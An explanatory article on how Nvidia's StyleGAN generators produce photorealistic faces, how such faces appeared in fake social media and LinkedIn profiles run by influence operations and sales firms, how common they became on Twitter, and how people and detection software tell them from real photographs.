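# Nvidia's StyleGAN and the use of generated faces in fake profiles

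## How StyleGAN generates a face

StyleGAN is a family of image generators best known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist. Researchers at Nvidia, the American chip maker, published StyleGAN in 2018, StyleGAN2 in 2019 and StyleGAN3 in 2021. Each version turns a list of 512 random numbers into one picture, which is a face if the model was trained on portraits. From 2019, these generated faces turned up as profile pictures on fake accounts run by spies, propagandists, spammers and sales firms.

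### Two networks trained against each other

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of system that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image, either from the generator or from a collection of real photographs, and estimates the probability that it is real. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, repeats the inventors' comparison of the two networks to counterfeiters and a policeman, with each side improving because the other does.

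Write $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate on a photograph $x$, and $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$. Training then pulls a single quantity in two directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The training program alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise this quantity and adjusting the generator to lower it. In practice, the generator's step usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, because the original form gives the generator very small gradients early on, when the discriminator rejects nearly every generated image. The generator never receives a photograph. Its only information about real faces is the gradient that comes back through the discriminator, which is in effect a list of the small pixel changes that would have raised the score. The discriminator is no longer needed after training.

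Training the two networks against each other is unstable. If the generator gets too far ahead, for instance, it may produce the same image from many different inputs. StyleGAN's predecessor, Progressive GAN, was largely the work of the same researchers. It made training more stable for large images by starting with 4×4-pixel images and adding layers to increase the resolution as training went on.

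Researchers usually compare generators using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They run a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones through InceptionV3, an image classifier, and measure how far apart the two sets are in the classifier's internal features. A lower FID is better. Because FID is calculated over a whole set of images, it can't be used to judge a single face.

### The training portraits

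*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the first StyleGAN and a new dataset, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), of 70,000 portraits at 1024×1024 pixels. The team collected only permissively licensed images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, filtered them automatically, and had crowd workers remove the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. FFHQ covers a wider range of ages, ethnicities, backgrounds, glasses and hats than the earlier CelebA-HQ. The team acknowledged that it also inherits all the biases of Flickr.

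Software then aligned and cropped every portrait. It located the facial landmarks, rotated the crop to match the tilt of the head and centred it on the face, so the eyes are in nearly the same place in every picture. A generator trained on FFHQ reproduces this eye position along with everything else the portraits have in common. The eye position later became one of the simplest clues for people looking for fake accounts.

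### From 512 numbers to a portrait

StyleGAN starts with a latent code $z$, 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve. A mapping network of eight layers turns $z$ into a second list of 512 numbers, $w$. A traditional generator instead feeds $z$ straight into its first layer.

StyleGAN's mapping network converts the latent code $z$ into a second code, $w$, to help deal with gaps in the training data. Suppose the training set contains no long-haired men. The distribution of $z$ is fixed in advance and has no matching gap, so a generator that works directly from $z$ has to warp its mapping until no region of the latent space produces a long-haired man. Hair length and masculinity then become entangled. The distribution of $w$ isn't fixed, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping. Karras and colleagues tested this by measuring how cleanly a flat boundary could divide latent codes according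 to 40 attributes, such as male or female. A traditional generator's $z$ scored 10.78 and the finished StyleGAN's $w$ scored 3.79 (lower is better).

The synthesis network produces the image. It has 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024. It starts every face from the same 4×4 grid with 512 channels, whose values are fixed after training. The differences between faces are added afterwards, layer by layer.

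Most of it enters as "style". Each layer holds a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where and how strongly some visual feature is present. For every feature map $x_i$, a learned transformation of $w$ supplies a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$. An operation known as adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) applies them:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

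The fraction subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which erases the map's previous overall strength. The style then sets a new strength, which the next AdaIN erases. Each style therefore controls only one convolution (the filtering step that combines neighbouring values into new features), so changing one group of styles affects only some aspects of a face.

Karras and colleagues demonstrated the effect by copying styles from one generated face to another. Coarse styles, at resolutions of 4×4 and 8×8, carried over the pose, face shape, general hair style and any eyeglasses. Middle styles, at 16×16 and 32×32, carried over smaller facial features, details of the hair and whether the eyes were open. Fine styles, from 64×64 upward, mainly changed the colour scheme and the smallest textures. To strengthen this separation, the team generated 90 percent of the images during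 training from two latent codes, switching between them at a random layer.

Some details of a portrait, such as the exact position of each hair, freckle or pore, are random. A traditional generator has to produce that randomness from its one input, which uses up capacity and often leaves visible repeating patterns. StyleGAN instead adds fresh random noise to every pixel after each convolution. Changing the noise while keeping $w$ the same produces the same person with individual hairs in different places. Without noise, the picture looks featureless and painted.

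On FFHQ, FID fell from 8.04 for Progressive GAN to 4.40 for the full StyleGAN design. More than three quarters of this improvement came from tuning the old generator (smoother resizing between layers, longer training and a different loss function), which lowered the score to 5.25. The mapping network, styles, noise and mixing together lowered it further to 4.40. Their larger contribution is probably control over the image, which FID does not measure.

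One more setting affects the faces that people actually see. Unusual faces are rare in the training data, so the generator renders them worst. The "truncation trick" avoids them by pulling every $w$ toward the average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With $\psi = 1$ nothing changes. With $\psi = 0.7$, the value used for the sample faces in the 2018 paper (applied only at resolutions up to 32×32), each code keeps 70 percent of its distance from the average. As $\psi$ shrinks, typical quality rises and variety falls, until at zero every code gives the same average face. Negative values produce a kind of opposite face, in which age, glasses, hair length and often gender flip. Karras and colleagues computed all their FID scores without truncation, so the scores apply to a more varied and less polished set of faces than the samples.

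### StyleGAN2 and the droplets

Many StyleGAN images contained small blobs that looked like drops of water. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* that the blobs were present inside the network even when none was visible in the finished image. They began at a resolution of around 64×64, appeared in every feature map and grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because a discriminator should detect such a regular flaw.

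The team traced the droplets to AdaIN, which normalizes each feature map separately and so destroys any information carried by the maps' relative strengths. The generator had apparently learned a way around this. If one small spot in a map has an enormous value, it dominates the standard deviation, and dividing by that shrinks everything else in the map. The size of that value therefore sets the strength of the rest of the map. Karras and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, but the evidence for it is good. When they removed the normalization, the droplets disappeared completely. With normalization in place, the droplet failed to form in perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were badly corrupted, as one would expect if the generator relied on it.

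Simply deleting the normalization would have spoiled the mixing of styles, since a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more and later layers cannot cope with that. The replacement, "demodulation", works on the weights of the convolution and leaves the picture's contents out of the calculation. First the style scales the weights, $w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$, where $w$ now stands for a weight, $i$ for the input map, $j$ for the output map and $k$ for the position within the filter. Then each output map's weights are divided by their overall length:

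$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} {w'_{ijk}}^2 + \epsilon}}$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an output map combines two input maps with weights (0.6, 0.8), a pair whose length is exactly 1. A style of (10, 1) changes the weights to (6, 0.8), whose length is $\sqrt{36.64} \approx 6.05$, so the output would be about six times too strong. Dividing the weights by this length gives about (0.99, 0.13). This returns the output to normal strength but keeps the style's effect, because the first map now outweighs the second by 7.5 to 1. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and have unit standard deviation, which is only roughly true of a real network. But the divisor depends only on the weights, so a spike in the picture can no longer change it, and the droplet no longer serves a purpose.

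The repair removed a defect that had been visible in most of the images, but FID, the standard measure of image quality, only went from 4.40 to 4.39. Karras and colleagues suspect the cause is the classifier behind FID, which responds more to texture than to shape. They show two generators of cat pictures with the same FID of 8.53, although one produces cat-shaped animals noticeably more often.

StyleGAN2 also made two changes to training. The first, path length regularization, penalises the generator when equal steps in $w$ produce unequal amounts of change in the image. This makes the mapping from code to image smoother, and it makes it easier to recover the code behind a given image and so tie a fake to its generator. The second change was to drop progressive growing, in which each resolution had briefly served as the final output. This had made the network tend to put details in certain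 places, so that teeth, for example, stayed facing the camera while the head turned. StyleGAN2 instead trains the whole network from the start, with added connections that let low resolutions dominate early in training and high ones later.

The new architecture lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.31. The team then noticed that the 1024×1024 images looked more like sharpened 512×512 ones. They doubled the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers, which lowered FID to 2.84.

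### StyleGAN3 and texture sticking

The last of the three versions addresses a fault that shows only in motion. When a StyleGAN2 face turns its head in an animation, the beard and skin texture tend to stay at the same pixels while the face moves beneath them. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) named this "texture sticking" in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*. It means that the network has information about where on the pixel grid it is drawing. Image borders and the per-pixel noise both provide this information, but the subtlest source is aliasing.

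A grid of pixels can represent detail only down to a certain fineness. Anything finer reappears as a false, coarser pattern, like the shimmer on a striped shirt on television. In a generator, this happens in two places. The first is where a layer enlarges the grid. If it turns a 4×4 grid into an 8×8 grid by repeating pixels, the old grid remains visible, and odd pixels can be distinguished from even ones. When this happens at every scale, the traces combine to give exact coordinates. Better filters make the traces fainter, but training amplifies even faint ones. The second is the nonlinearity, a simple function applied after each convolution, such as one that sets negative values to zero. It can create edges too sharp for the grid.

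The redesign treats each feature map as samples of a continuous signal, much as audio engineers treat a digital recording. It uses far stronger filters whenever it enlarges a feature map. For each nonlinearity, the network doubles the resolution, applies the function, filters out the excess detail and shrinks the result again. A ten-pixel margin around the canvas hides the borders. The network starts from smooth waves instead of a learned 4×4 grid, and it no longer uses the noise inputs of the 2018 version. It has two variants, StyleGAN3-T for shifts and StyleGAN3-R for shifts and rotations.

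To test the new design, Karras and colleagues shifted the network's input, generated an image, and compared it with the unshifted image moved by the same amount. If texture follows the face, the two should match. The score for this property, called translation equivariance, rose on FFHQ from about 14 decibels for StyleGAN2 to 61 for StyleGAN3-T and 65 for StyleGAN3-R. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in squared error, so even the smaller gain cuts the error by a factor of more than 50,000. Image quality stayed about level, with an FID of 2.70 for StyleGAN2, 2.79 for StyleGAN3-T and 3.07 for StyleGAN3-R, but training took 42 percent longer for StyleGAN3-T and 103 percent longer for StyleGAN3-R. StyleGAN3 therefore offers little advantage over StyleGAN2 for making a still profile picture.

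The scores 4.40, 2.84 and 2.79 are not a reliable record of steady progress, because the team computed FID differently in each paper and only scores from the same paper are safe to compare. In 2018 they compared generated faces with 50,000 randomly drawn training images and reported the lowest value seen during training. In 2019 they averaged ten computations. In 2021 they used all the training images. The model they called "StyleGAN2" in 2021 was a modified version with the wave-based input, which is partly why it scored 2.70 there and 2.84 in the original StyleGAN2 paper.

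### After StyleGAN

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have since become the foundation of many text-to-image systems, and Shirvani describes flow matching, a related method that needs fewer steps, as the more recent development. GANs keep the clear advantage of producing an image in a single pass. On FFHQ at 256×256, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, reached an FID of 2.75 with a simplified GAN, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes. Their generator has no mapping network or styles, so it lacks the control over pose, hair and colour that set StyleGAN apart, and they say it is unsuited to image editing as it stands. Other recent GANs have moved from faces to ImageNet, a broad collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet, Hyun, Lee and Heo scored 2.18 in *Scalable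 GANs with Transformers* (2025), which kept a small mapping network and a style vector, and 1.56 in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), still behind the best multi-step diffusion model in their comparison, at 1.13. Adversarial training is also used with diffusion models, and in *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used a discriminator to turn large ones into generators that need only one step. FFHQ is still in use too, and *MixFlow* (2026) includes it, at 64×64 pixels, among the tests of a new flow model.

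## How generated faces entered fake profiles, and how common they became

Nvidia described StyleGAN in December 2018 and released the code in February 2019. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that the project's GitHub page held the source code and the training portraits. Nvidia estimated that training a model for 1024×1024 images from scratch would take a week on eight of its Tesla V100 processors, or five weeks on one. But it also offered trained generators for download, so anyone with a high-end graphics card could make faces without training a model first.

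Karras and colleagues released StyleGAN2 under a non-commercial license, the Nvidia Source Code License-NC. Nvidia's download page for the trained generators, *StyleGAN2 pretrained models*, lists the same restriction. These terms may constrain a company that sells faces openly, but they are unlikely to deter someone who already uses a fake account.

A website soon removed the need for a graphics card. Phillip Wang, a software engineer who had worked at Uber, launched ThisPersonDoesNotExist in February 2019. It ran StyleGAN and showed a new face each time a visitor refreshed the page. According to *'This Person Does Not Exist' Creator Reveals His Site's Creepy Origin Story* (Paez), Wang first posted it to a closed Facebook group to persuade a few friends to join his AI research. Within a day he decided that the public should see it too. He said he wanted to raise awareness because people who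 had never heard of the technology were the most vulnerable to it. The site had about 4.2 million visits early on. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) notes that it switched to StyleGAN2 shortly after that model came out. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024) still listed the site as an easy way for people without technical skills to download large numbers of faces.

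Another site, Generated Photos, sold faces. Its customers could choose the age, sex, ethnicity and emotion (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022, *This salesperson does not exist*). The company trained its own GANs on proprietary photographs. Yang and colleagues obtained 10,000 of its faces for research and found none of the defects common in the fake profiles they had collected.

A fake account can also use a stock photo or a picture stolen from a stranger, but investigators can often trace these with a reverse image search, which looks for copies elsewhere on the web. A generated face has no original to find. Ben Nimmo, who led threat intelligence at Facebook's parent company Meta, told Bond (2022), in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*, that it also has no owner who might recognise it and complain. The advantage shrinks if the same face appears twice.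 Goldstein and DiResta found the face of one LinkedIn persona in the Generated Photos catalogue with a different background. Ricker and colleagues found a spam network in which 99 percent of the accounts used pictures that also appeared on other accounts in their data.

### Four cases

By March 2019, a LinkedIn member called Katie Jones was connecting with people in Washington's foreign policy circles. Her profile listed a job at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and degrees from the University of Michigan. The think tank said it employed no one by that name, and the university could find no such graduate. In *Experts*, an Associated Press investigation, Satter (2019) found that the profile had only 52 connections, but that they included a deputy assistant secretary of state and a senior aide to a senator. Several people with experience of generated portraits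 examined the picture by eye and concluded that a GAN had made it. Specialists thought the account's activity was typical of espionage, and one suspected a state was behind it, but nobody identified an operator or a country. The profile disappeared shortly after the AP contacted LinkedIn.

In December 2019, Facebook removed a network that included accounts with AI-generated profile photos and promoted The BL (The Beauty of Life), a news outlet that supported Donald Trump. Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) listed 610 Facebook accounts, 156 groups, 89 pages and 72 Instagram accounts. Many of the fake accounts administered pro-Trump groups, and people in Vietnam ran much of the operation. Facebook and outside researchers linked the network to the Epoch Media Group, which is associated with the newspaper *The Epoch Times*.

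Two research groups, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, had studied part of the network before the removal. DFRLab (2019) reported that "dozens" of the fake accounts had generated faces, and called this the first large-scale use its researchers knew of. Wired reported 18 generated images. Both figures could be right if some accounts shared a picture, but neither DFRLab nor Wired reported that. Since the researchers saw only part of the network, the full number may have been higher, but there is no evidence that most of the 610 accounts had a generated face. Some accounts used photographs from elsewhere online, occasionally of a person whose sex didn't match the account's name.

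The PeaceData operation, in 2020, was far smaller. It posed as an independent left-wing news site, and its invented editors recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Graphika examined six of the editors' portraits and concluded that all were GAN images. Facebook linked the operation to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that had earlier targeted American voters. The Next Web reported that Facebook had found 13 accounts and two pages, and that Twitter had suspended five accounts. About 14,000 accounts followed the two Facebook pages, but just over 200 of them followed the English one.

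*This salesperson does not exist* describes the largest of the four collections, which came from ordinary business. In December 2021, one of its two researchers received a LinkedIn sales pitch from "Keenan Ramsey", who supposedly worked for the communications company RingCentral. The portrait looked generated, so Goldstein and DiResta followed LinkedIn's suggestions of similar profiles and looked through company staff lists until they had 1,003 accounts, which named at least 63 current employers. They stopped there because they had enough to prove their point, so 1,003 is not an estimate of the total. To check their judgement, they sent 975 of the pictures to Sensity, a company with detection software. The software gave 968 of them a probability above 90 percent of being GAN images and attributed the overwhelming majority to StyleGAN2.

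The operators gave these personas convincing histories. Together, the profiles claimed degrees from more than 250 universities and had liked over 60,000 posts. The operators used them for lead generation, the practice of finding potential customers and passing the promising ones to a human salesperson. A real RingCentral employee followed up on Ramsey's message, but the researchers could not tell whether the company knew that Ramsey was fictitious. Outside firms ran some of the accounts for their clients, and one advertised "AI-generated avatars" on its website. It is often unclear who was responsible for a particular account.

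### How common they were

Meta said that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it took down in 2022 used GAN-generated profile pictures. Yang and colleagues estimated that between 0.021 and 0.044 percent of active Twitter accounts had such a picture, and Ricker and colleagues found that 0.052 percent of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures were GAN-generated.

These figures are compatible because generated faces can be standard among propagandists and still be very rare on a platform as a whole. Meta counted networks that it had already identified as influence operations. Each network that used generated faces counted once, however many of its accounts had them. A few dozen accounts would be enough for The BL's network to count. The Twitter researchers counted individual users in a broad sample, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with influence operations.

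Meta's figure may also be higher than the true share among all operations, including those nobody caught. Nimmo told Bond that investigators had learned to recognise the faces and treated them as one more sign of a fake account. If the faces helped Meta find networks, networks that used them would be overrepresented among the ones it removed.

Yang and colleagues collected their sample of 254,275 users on 1 June 2023 from a live feed of 1 percent of all tweets. Software selected 1,181 profile pictures whose eyes were in the positions typical of GAN faces, and two researchers then judged each one independently. Both rated 54 pictures "highly likely" to be generated, which gives the estimate of 0.021 percent. Both rated 113 pictures, or 0.044 percent, at least "likely" to be generated. A separate count found about 40 million daily active users, so these rates imply roughly 8,500 to 17,900 such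 accounts a day. Yang and colleagues call this a lower bound because their method can miss faces that someone has tilted or stretched, as well as faces from newer generators.

Ricker and colleagues used the same kind of feed from 7 to 15 March 2023. They trained a classifier on ThisPersonDoesNotExist pictures that they had uploaded to Twitter and downloaded again, so that it would learn from images with Twitter's compression. The classifier flagged 7,723 of 14,989,385 profile pictures. Tests on labelled pictures suggested that it missed about 3 percent of generated faces of this type and that about 1.4 percent of the pictures it flagged were real, which would barely change the result. The classifier was not designed to detect faces from other generators, and this is a larger source of uncertainty.

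Ricker and colleagues attribute the gap between the two estimates to their better detection and to excluding users with Twitter's default picture. A single spam network probably also raised their estimate. In their data, 1,996 of the accounts with generated faces had exactly 106 followers, and they traced these to a network created almost entirely between 16 and 20 February 2023. Without those accounts, the share would fall from 0.052 percent to about 0.038 percent, which is within Yang and colleagues' range.

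Both studies cover only Twitter users who posted during the sampling period. Twitter then ended free access to its data, so the researchers could not repeat the measurement. They had no comparable data for Facebook or LinkedIn.

### What the accounts did

Between November 2022 and January 2024, Yang and colleagues also collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with generated faces. A Twitter user who tracks fake accounts had flagged some of them, and the researchers found the others themselves. The collection is a set of examples, so the size of each group in it does not show how common that activity was on Twitter.

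| Accounts | Main activity or feature |
|---:|---|
| 1,066 | Retweeted the same set of accounts |
| 246 | Replied to users with fabricated screenshots of Elon Musk's posts, which directed readers to scam websites |
| 67 | Posted text written by ChatGPT |
| 18 | Amplified one particular Twitter user |
| 11 | Paid for Twitter's blue checkmark |
| 5 | Posted repetitive hashtags and links |
| 7 | Belonged to no identified group |

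The purpose of the largest group is unclear. Its accounts most often retweeted Musk, Donald Trump Jr., Fox News, the US president's official account and Crunchyroll, an anime distributor. They averaged about 10 followers and 15 tweets, compared with 68 followers and 509 tweets for the other accounts. A bot detection tool labelled 75 percent of all the collected accounts as likely bots.

Ricker and colleagues studied a much larger sample, which also consisted mostly of minor accounts. The median account with a generated face had 60 followers, compared with 165 for other users, and more than half of the accounts with generated faces were created in the first months of 2023. The researchers found large clusters of tweets about cryptocurrency giveaways and pornography. Almost all the Turkish tweets from accounts that later disappeared advertised pornography or escort services. Politics was more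 prominent among accounts that remained active. Of the 1,000 accounts still active in early 2024 that the researchers visited, 36 percent posted mainly about politics and 33 percent about finance, mostly cryptocurrency.

### Whether the face made a difference

None of the four cases shows that an account succeeded because its face was generated. Many who accepted Katie Jones's invitation told the AP they routinely connect with strangers. Paul Winfree, an economist under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve, said he accepted every request. PeaceData's editors persuaded real journalists to write for them, but the offer of work may have been enough to do that without the generated faces. Goldstein and DiResta say they did not test whether generated pictures helped the sales accounts.

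Some experimental evidence suggests that such faces do not put people off. Ricker and colleagues cite a user study by Mink and colleagues of LinkedIn profiles with generated faces or text. Even participants who had been warned about fake accounts accepted 43 percent of the connection requests. This does not show that a generated face works better than a stolen photograph. To test that, researchers would need to compare accounts that differ only in the source of the picture, and measure how many people accept their requests and how long the accounts stay online.

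A generated face could help a fake account survive, because it defeats a reverse image search, but it may also attract a trained investigator's attention. Nine months after Ricker and colleagues collected their data, Twitter had suspended 52 percent of the accounts with generated faces and only 5 percent of a random sample of its users. The gap can't be attributed to the pictures, because many of the suspended accounts were also sending spam, and they weren't compared with spammers who used stolen photographs.

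### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Operators had already begun to adapt GAN portraits in an operation that Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory called Unheard Voice. For one persona, they pasted what was probably a GAN face onto the body of a man from a fashion blog and placed him in front of a building at the University of Baghdad. Graphika found the body and the background through reverse image searches, but its usual checks were less effective because the face had been moved and resized. Graphika judged the technique too laborious for a large network at the time.

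In 2024, Ricker and colleagues expected ThisPersonDoesNotExist to be the main source of generated profile pictures, because most alternatives required technical skill, time or money. Newer tools have weakened that argument by making custom pictures much easier to obtain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a portrait of an invented receptionist that a romance scammer in Cambodia made with ChatGPT. The report also describes fake lawyers whose profile pictures the scammers had apparently taken from social media or generated with AI.

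OpenAI does not name the type of generator behind the lawyers' portraits. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation in which seven invented journalists pitched articles to real publications. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) captions their portraits as AI-made but does not specify how they were made. It is therefore unclear whether these operators were still using GANs or had moved to diffusion models, and the Twitter estimates from 2023 are too old to show which.

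The Iranian operation used fake writers to approach real editors, whereas PeaceData had used fake editors to recruit real writers. One of the fake writers, "Ervin B. Hoskins", placed a column about the war with Iran in a small Florida newspaper (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports nearly 100 published or republished articles across about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's own social media comments attracted little attention, so it probably gained more from the publications' existing readers than from any profile picture.

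Other operators have put most of their effort into inventing an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fictitious research centre and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know who was behind it. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One author page used the name and photograph of a real Australian professor of food chemistry above an article about migration. The institute's social media posts generally drew few views, although several related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

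Video has also made real faces more useful to operators. *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026) documents 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, replaced their voices and redrew their lips to match new scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. From August to early November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. The researchers conclude that the operators were almost certainly outside North America, but could not establish who they were or what they wanted. By using real people, the operators gave up the protection that had made generated portraits attractive, because the original videos were still online and the researchers could compare them with the fakes frame by frame.

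## How people and software tell generated faces from photographs

A generated portrait has no original photograph to compare it with, so anyone who doubts a profile picture has to judge the picture itself. Most people do this badly without help. Software does better, but each method relies on a particular trace left by the generator or its training portraits, and fails when that trace is missing.

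### What people can see unaided

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. In one experiment, 315 people each viewed 128 faces, one at a time, and judged whether they were real or generated. They were right 48.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than expected from guessing. Another 219 people, who first learned about common flaws in generated faces and received feedback after every picture, were right 59.0 percent of the time.

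In a third experiment, 223 people rated faces for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. Generated faces scored 7.7 percent higher than real ones, according to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). A later study led by Alexis McGuire, with Nightingale and Farid on the team, found a similar gap for GAN faces and a larger one for diffusion faces. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives average ratings of 4.03 for photographs, 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.70 for diffusion faces. Participants trusted the diffusion faces more than the GAN faces even though they found them less realistic. The differences are small, and a higher trust rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone would accept a stranger's request.

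People judge some generated faces to be human more often than real ones. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, described in Biometric Update's *Study finds people believe AI-generated faces are real, especially white ones*, 124 participants judged 66 percent of the generated White faces to be human, but only 51 percent of the real White faces. The researchers called this "AI hyperrealism". They think this happens because generated faces look more average and familiar than real ones, and people take those qualities as signs of a real person. The truncation trick, which pulls every face toward the average, may add to the effect.

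Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found the same effect with StyleGAN3. Typical viewers caught only about 31 percent of the generated faces. To separate skill from a habit of answering "real", the team calculated each person's sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated faces that the person calls fake, $F$ is the share of photographs that the person calls fake, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of zero. Untrained viewers averaged −0.49, so they called photographs fake more often than they called generated faces fake.

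### Whether training helps

Gray and colleagues gave another group about five minutes of training on flaws such as a single middle tooth or odd hair at the edge of the face. This group caught 51 percent of the generated faces, but its $d'$ of −0.07 was no better than guessing. The training removed the illusion and made people more likely to call any face fake, but it did not give them a useful ability to tell generated faces from photographs. Super-recognizers, people with exceptional memory for faces, caught 41 percent without training and 64 percent with it, and their $d'$ after training was 0.74, clearly above chance.

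Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, reached a more hopeful result with 524 people and five generators. Each participant saw faces from only one generator, mixed with FFHQ photographs. Some received general training on all five generators, and others received shorter training on the one they would be tested on. These are the average accuracies on single pictures, before and after:

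| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---:|---:|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (a 2023 GAN) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

StyleGAN2, the oldest generator in the table, was the hardest to detect. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5's image generator tended to make people look too polished, which untrained viewers noticed. Both date from 2024 or 2025, so StyleGAN2's advantage over current generators may already have shrunk. General training lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5, mainly because people began to mistake real photographs for generated ones.

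Everyone who took the second test in this experiment had been trained, so practice or easier pictures could explain part of the gains. When 342 of the original participants returned after five months, accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. They saw the same pictures again, which may have helped, but their results on new pictures were similar.

Gray's untrained viewers did worse than chance on StyleGAN3, while Guo's scored 65 percent. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. Gray and colleagues excluded faces with hats or glasses, whereas 68 percent of Guo's participants said they had looked for flaws in accessories. But accessories can't explain all of it, because when Sulimani and colleagues cropped faces from Generated Photos to grey ovals without hair or accessories, 54 people still classified about 65 percent correctly, most often citing skin texture.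 The real faces in that study came from a separate research database, so participants may have relied partly on differences between the two collections.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues tried a different kind of training, which directed people's attention to six qualities of the whole face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 participants improved and average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have begun at about half or lower. Comparison with a separate group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause, and the result was replicated online. This is the best result so far for training ordinary viewers, but the sample was small. The team has yet to find out whether the skill carries over from StyleGAN to other generators, according to the Australian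 National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026).

The website Which Face Is Real? also lets people practice. According to its *Methodology*, the site pairs a portrait from FFHQ with one from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, and the visitor picks the photograph. This is usually easier than judging a profile picture, because the visitor knows that exactly one of the two is fake. In Guo's experiment, untrained people did about five points better on such pairs than on single StyleGAN2 faces.

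### Visible defects

To look for defects, an investigator needs a reasonably large copy of the picture to check whether its parts make sense together. Yang and colleagues recommend looking at hats, glasses, ears, earrings, necklaces, collars and backgrounds. In the fake profiles they collected, glasses frames sank into the face, earrings merged with the ear, and collars had patterns that would be impossible in real cloth.

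Guo and colleagues counted these defects in 100 pictures from each generator. The figures for earrings and glasses include only pictures that showed these items.

| Defect | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right earrings differ | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Two sides of the glasses differ | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Clothing differs from left to right | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% | none |
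| Meaningless or impossible background | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% | none |
| Ear runs into the hair | 1–20% | 20–50% | 1–20% | none |
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Abnormal skin pattern | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | none |
| Overly perfect style | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |

The GANs' defects appear mostly at the edges of the picture, probably because of the training portraits. The eyes and mouth were in nearly the same place in every portrait, but only some portraits included earrings, and the backgrounds had little in common.

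StyleGAN3 did not improve on StyleGAN2 in any row of the table. Nvidia's researchers redesigned it for motion, so the lack of improvement fits its purpose. It also introduced a flaw, small oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that are hard to see without magnifying the picture.

Looking for defects fails when a generated face has no visible ones. A person who makes a fake profile needs only one good picture and can discard the bad ones, and faces bought from Generated Photos may have no defects to begin with. A small or heavily compressed copy can also hide them. People also mistake real photographs for generated ones, since real people sometimes wear odd earrings or stand in front of blurred backgrounds.

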